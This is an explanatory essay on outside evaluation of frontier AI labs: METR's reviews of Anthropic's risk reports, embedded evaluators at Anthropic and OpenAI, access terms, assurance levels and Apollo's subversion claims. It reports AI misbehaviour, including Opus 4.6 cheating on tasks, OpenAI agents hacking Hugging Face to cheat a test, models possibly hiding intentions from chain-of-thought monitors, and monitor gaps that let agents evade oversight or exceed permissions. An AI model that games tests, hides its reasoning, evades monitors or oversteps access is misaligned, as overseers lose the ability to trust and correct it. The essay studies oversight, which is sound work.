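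During the first review, METR's request for details exposed a mistake by Anthropic. METR had given Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including some about the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's argument relied partly on reading this text for signs of bad intentions. If training had penalised the model for expressing such intentions there, it might have learned to stop writing them down while still having them. Anthropic first answered that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic's staff knew far more about the model than METR did, but their first answer was still unreliable.

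METR also tried to check the answers against what employees knew. It asked to interview people who had not seen their employer's responses, which is close to blind verification. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistency. One interview is a weak check. If a fifth of the employees who knew the facts would have contradicted the checklist, interviewing one of them at random would miss the problem 80 per cent of the time, and interviewing ten would miss it about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). METR also had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model.

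### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff to argue that Opus 4.6 had limited abilities. It reported that none of the 16 participants thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools around it. METR compared this with a fuller account in another Anthropic document. In that account, three participants had at first called such a replacement likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers to no after a follow-up.

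METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on those five people, but was very uncertain how much. The five may instead have misunderstood the question. But a follow-up sent only to people who said yes can only lower the number of yeses. Anthropic could have avoided this by sending the same follow-up to the eleven who had said no, some of whom might also have misunderstood the question.

Even if sixteen participants had all firmly answered no, up to 17 per cent of the staff could still believe the opposite, according to the formula for clean samples and assuming that Anthropic had picked the participants at random. More importantly, a survey measures what people believe about a model, and they may be wrong. METR recommended tests that could put an upper limit on what the model can do.

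The May review also centred on a staff survey. METR found that the survey had too few participants, that its answer options were too coarse, and that there was a problem with how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a no, which anyone with the completed forms could have caught but a reader of the published summary could not.

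### Whether the tests would catch a bad model

METR disagreed with Anthropic most persistently about the alignment assessment, the set of tests meant to reveal whether a model has harmful goals. In the first review, METR suggested that Opus 4 might have learned to recognise a test without reasoning about it in writing, in which case a reader of its chain of thought would see nothing unusual. METR considered this unlikely to matter much for Opus 4, whose abilities were limited, but thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out the possibility.

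By March there was some evidence for the objection. METR knew of minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that the assessment had not caught, and suspected there was more. While measuring the model's abilities, it had found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not looked for cheating in exactly the same way both times. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding harmful goals from the assessment. METR said it was uncertain about this claim, the only one it rated in that review with which it did not at least mostly agree.

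An essay from Redwood Research describes two ways to show that an alignment assessment is reliable. Researchers can find out whether the model is capable of fooling the tests, or plant bad behaviour in similar models and see whether the tests catch it. According to the essay, the existing evidence of both kinds is weak. Anthropic had cited experiments of the second kind in its first report, in which human and AI auditors found the planted behaviour. METR was not surprised, because the behaviour was common, easy to trigger and strange enough to notice; a subtle or rare fault would be a much harder test.

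Rare misbehaviour can also escape a monitor that checks too few sessions. In March, METR recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all use of Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of 10 per cent. If that 10 per cent were a random sample and the monitor recognised every bad session in it, five bad sessions would still all go undetected 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

Anthropic had published a high score for Opus 4.6 on a test of whether a model can complete a secret side task without attracting attention. It later volunteered to METR, in private, that the experiments had methodological flaws and that the model was probably less capable than the score implied. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected flaws in Anthropic's other experiments. Both changes were reasonable, and the second matters because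 the same sort of flaw in a different test could have made a dangerous model seem safe.

### The right verdict on inadequate evidence

In its May review, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of what people had learned after the model's release. METR's own evaluations had indicated that the model could not do research and development in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. A lack of reports is more informative here than for many other dangers, because a company that had automated a whole field of research would have reasons to announce it, whereas a successful hacker would keep quiet. METR's confidence in March had also depended partly on weeks of public use without a major incident.

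A regulator that must decide before release has none of this evidence. If METR had given the regulator an opinion of the third argument on the day the model came out, that opinion would probably have been unfavourable, although the verdict under review seems to have been right. Waiting a few weeks might have been the easiest check, but only if somebody could use the model in the meantime without much risk.

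METR published reviews of both the original and the revised arguments, and recommends that readers start with the original. This lets them see how good Anthropic's argument was before anyone had checked it. Readers who saw only the final versions would find a sound report and a reviewer satisfied with it, and might conclude that the review had been unnecessary.

Some of METR's reasons remain private. In March, METR marked certain objections as resolved by private correspondence. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with safety research. METR objected that this finding meant little unless the cause was known, and withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause privately. Readers can't see what METR verified, so they have to accept the result on METR's standing.

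Anthropic also had the right to veto the March review. The power to suppress unfavourable reviews doesn't in itself make a favourable one weaker evidence, because Anthropic would have allowed a favourable one whether or not the model was safe. It does make a missing review hard to interpret, but METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so a veto would have been conspicuous. The greater danger is that a reviewer softens its criticism to avoid a veto. METR reported that it made only one change for Anthropic, rewording a minor objection to reveal less about how the models' training differed. It also said it wanted future publication reviews to cover only redactions.

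### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Reviewers of a written argument depend heavily on what the company included, and testers of a finished model miss what happened during its development. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst harm could occur while a company is still using a model internally. Much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by questioning a model over the internet.

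Apollo's main example dates from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They spent six days at OpenAI in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they acknowledged that the agents' judgement and reliability were significantly worse than those of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Anyone who relies on such an investigation needs to know how often the agents were wrong, which people could estimate by reading a random sample of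 the same material themselves.

METR and Redwood Research also ran a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test the system the company uses to monitor its own agents. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, could see internal code and documents, and could speak to some technical staff. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, in The Straits Times, reports that they found several weaknesses, some of which could have let agents avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions.

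OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood were not free to disclose what kinds of information OpenAI had removed, so readers cannot tell whether something missing from the summary was also missing from the work. Some secrecy was clearly sensible, since a detailed account of an unrepaired weakness would help anyone who wanted to exploit it. That reason applies less once the company has repaired the weakness, and it never justified hiding the number of redactions.

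OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. The company is vouching for its own repairs, and a repair may stop the exact attack in the report but leave a close variant open. The same two researchers would have been well placed to check for this. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system during the pilot, so their findings describe the system as it stood on or before 21 July.

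### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices, with company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, which differ in what an evaluator may see and in who decides what it may publish.

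| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Its findings without approval, though Anthropic may redact some details and the evaluator may publicly challenge this |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as in the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After that review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

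For a reader, the right to publish matters more than the difference in access between the second and third tiers. Suppose ten first-tier evaluators each investigate a narrow question and three find a serious problem. If Anthropic approved only the favourable reports, the public would see seven investigations and no problems. The reports would contain nothing false, but a regulator that used them as a track record would badly misjudge Anthropic's models. The regulator could guard against this by asking for a list of every investigation started, including those that were never published.

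In the third tier, METR can publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's consent. It can also object publicly to a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Readers then at least learn that METR thinks something important is missing.

METR's team works in isolation, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see its work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This limits leaks, but it also prevents the colleagues best able to spot mistakes in the team's reasoning from checking it before publication.

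The arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, raises more doubt about independence. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay directly for the work, which the firm's AI business, Faculty, will lead. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Faculty may be capable of finding a fault in Claude, but its parent company would have a commercial reason to regret it if Faculty did. The nonprofits that Anthropic was discussing pilots with would use their own funding.

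### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Each has a separate task (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*; Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
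|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the employees it may interview and may withhold some information |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the access it has agreed |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
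| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo has disclosed its terms in the most detail. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, including a list of questions they could not assess. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or harmful to its intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove evidence from a report, but Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

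Apollo also may not publish anything that rests on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, according to its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes. The rule helps prevent Apollo from publishing an employee's misunderstanding as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the use of evidence that would be hard to find any other way. Readers should take a refusal seriously, though it doesn't show whether the employee was right.

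Several researchers thought the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem to have permission to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. The main complaint in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, is that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms.

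OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI adopted voluntarily, and considers the partners credible. But he agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

OpenAI's stated reasons for outside assessment strengthen the critics' case. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company said that such work helps validate safety claims and protects against blind spots. An assessor with approved documents and approved interviewees can validate a good deal, but blind spots are harder to find because the company doesn't know where they are and so can't choose the right interviewees. Von Arx makes the same point about interviews, in which employees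 can tell assessors what they have missed. METR's first review of Anthropic used a better method, in which the company issued an open call for volunteers and METR could also approach other employees privately.

### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have some good reasons to withhold information from evaluators. Clubic reports that some of what Anthropic knows would help malicious people, and that other details, such as how it trains models and how much computing power it has, are trade secrets. Evaluators may also work for competitors, so Anthropic withholds its models' architecture by default. It says it generally tries to share the architecture when the stakes justify it. If a company feared that everything it disclosed would reach a rival, it might admit no evaluators.

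The same fact can be both a trade secret and important evidence about risk, which NDTV reports has led to disputes between evaluators and companies. In the case covered by METR's first review, Anthropic had redacted its estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4, along with details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR considered these the only redactions relevant to its assessment, and thought they were justified. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had shared such an estimate with METR, so the public knows that someone outside the company has seen the figure, although it remains unpublished.

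Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that bank examiners, who otherwise keep most of what they learn confidential, report to a public authority that can read everything and order the bank to change. METR reports to the public, which can't see everything or order Anthropic to do anything. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators, whereas banks don't choose their examiners. If evaluators also had to give an unredacted report to a regulator, the companies could keep their secrets from competitors while still disclosing them to someone who could act on them.

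More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, so they have an interest in the terms and know unusually well how terms can go wrong. Under the proposed conditions, evaluators would disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies could redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a limited time. Evaluators could take their findings directly to the company's board.

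The signatories also want companies to embed several organisations and encourage them to publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff. A second evaluator is often most useful when it disagrees, as the Spanish laboratory did in the Mayfield case. A joint statement limited to what every evaluator accepted would hide such disagreements. OpenAI's plan has four assessors, which satisfies the request for several, but they mostly examine different things, so they will have few opportunities to contradict each other.

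The letter's signatories do not count an evaluator as independent if it has other significant business with the company, which on its face would rule out Accenture. They also ask for the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, direct private conversations with staff, and protection from retaliation. By these standards, METR's position at Anthropic is much stronger than any that OpenAI has announced, though METR still cannot see the architecture of the models it assesses.

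### Levels of assurance

Readers of a favourable report need to know how much the auditor took on the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines more of the company.

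AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all companies near the forefront of AI. An auditor at this level who tested the imaginary model for hacking might still have to take the developer's word that the public would get the same model. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine its risks more broadly. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. An AAL-2 auditor could check the developer's statements against its internal records, but would still have to trust that the records were genuine and that none had been withheld.

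An AAL-3 auditor would make even fewer assumptions, across all the relevant systems and procedures. Only at AAL-4 could she rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is yet technically or organisationally feasible. Attested test runs could remove the auditor's assumption about which model she had tested, but no one has a comparable way to show that a company has handed over every relevant document.

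The scale measures how much the auditor trusts the company, but not how much a reader should trust the auditor. An auditor with complete access who detects every lie could still choose a test that is too easy. To address this, Brundage and colleagues recommend that funders pay for studies of audit quality, and that policymakers create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, with power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. If the developer gave the imaginary model better tools the day after its clearance, the clearance would expire even if nobody had proved it false. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that would sell or perform such audits, but having those audits inspected would be inconvenient for them.

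### Claims that evidence could refute

A conclusion such as "the risk is very low" is hard to test, because almost any result is compatible with it. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that evaluators instead try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. A second proposal, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence before it continues. They concern subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors under control:

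1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

The four claims that Apollo is assessing at OpenAI differ in how an evaluator could show them to be false. A single log of a model disabling its own monitor would refute the third, and anyone who could read the log could confirm it. Training records might show that a model had earned rewards for behaviour of this kind, which would be strong evidence against the first. To test the fourth, evaluators could plant examples of subversive reasoning and count how many the monitors caught. The second claim is a clearance and has the usual weaknesses of one.

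The evidence for the third claim depends on the fourth. Suppose a model had attempted subversion three times during internal use. If OpenAI's monitors caught 90 per cent of attempts, the chance that they would miss all three is 0.1 per cent. If they caught only 20 per cent, the chance would be about 51 per cent, and a clean record would mean very little. An evaluator should therefore measure how often the monitors catch attempts before relying much on the logs.

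Specific claims make an assessment easier to check, but they also narrow it. UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods. A danger that nobody thought to make a claim about would fall outside all four claims. METR's assessment at OpenAI is better suited to finding such a danger, because METR may follow whatever looks suspicious in the training run it examines, but its results will be harder to summarise as a yes or a no.
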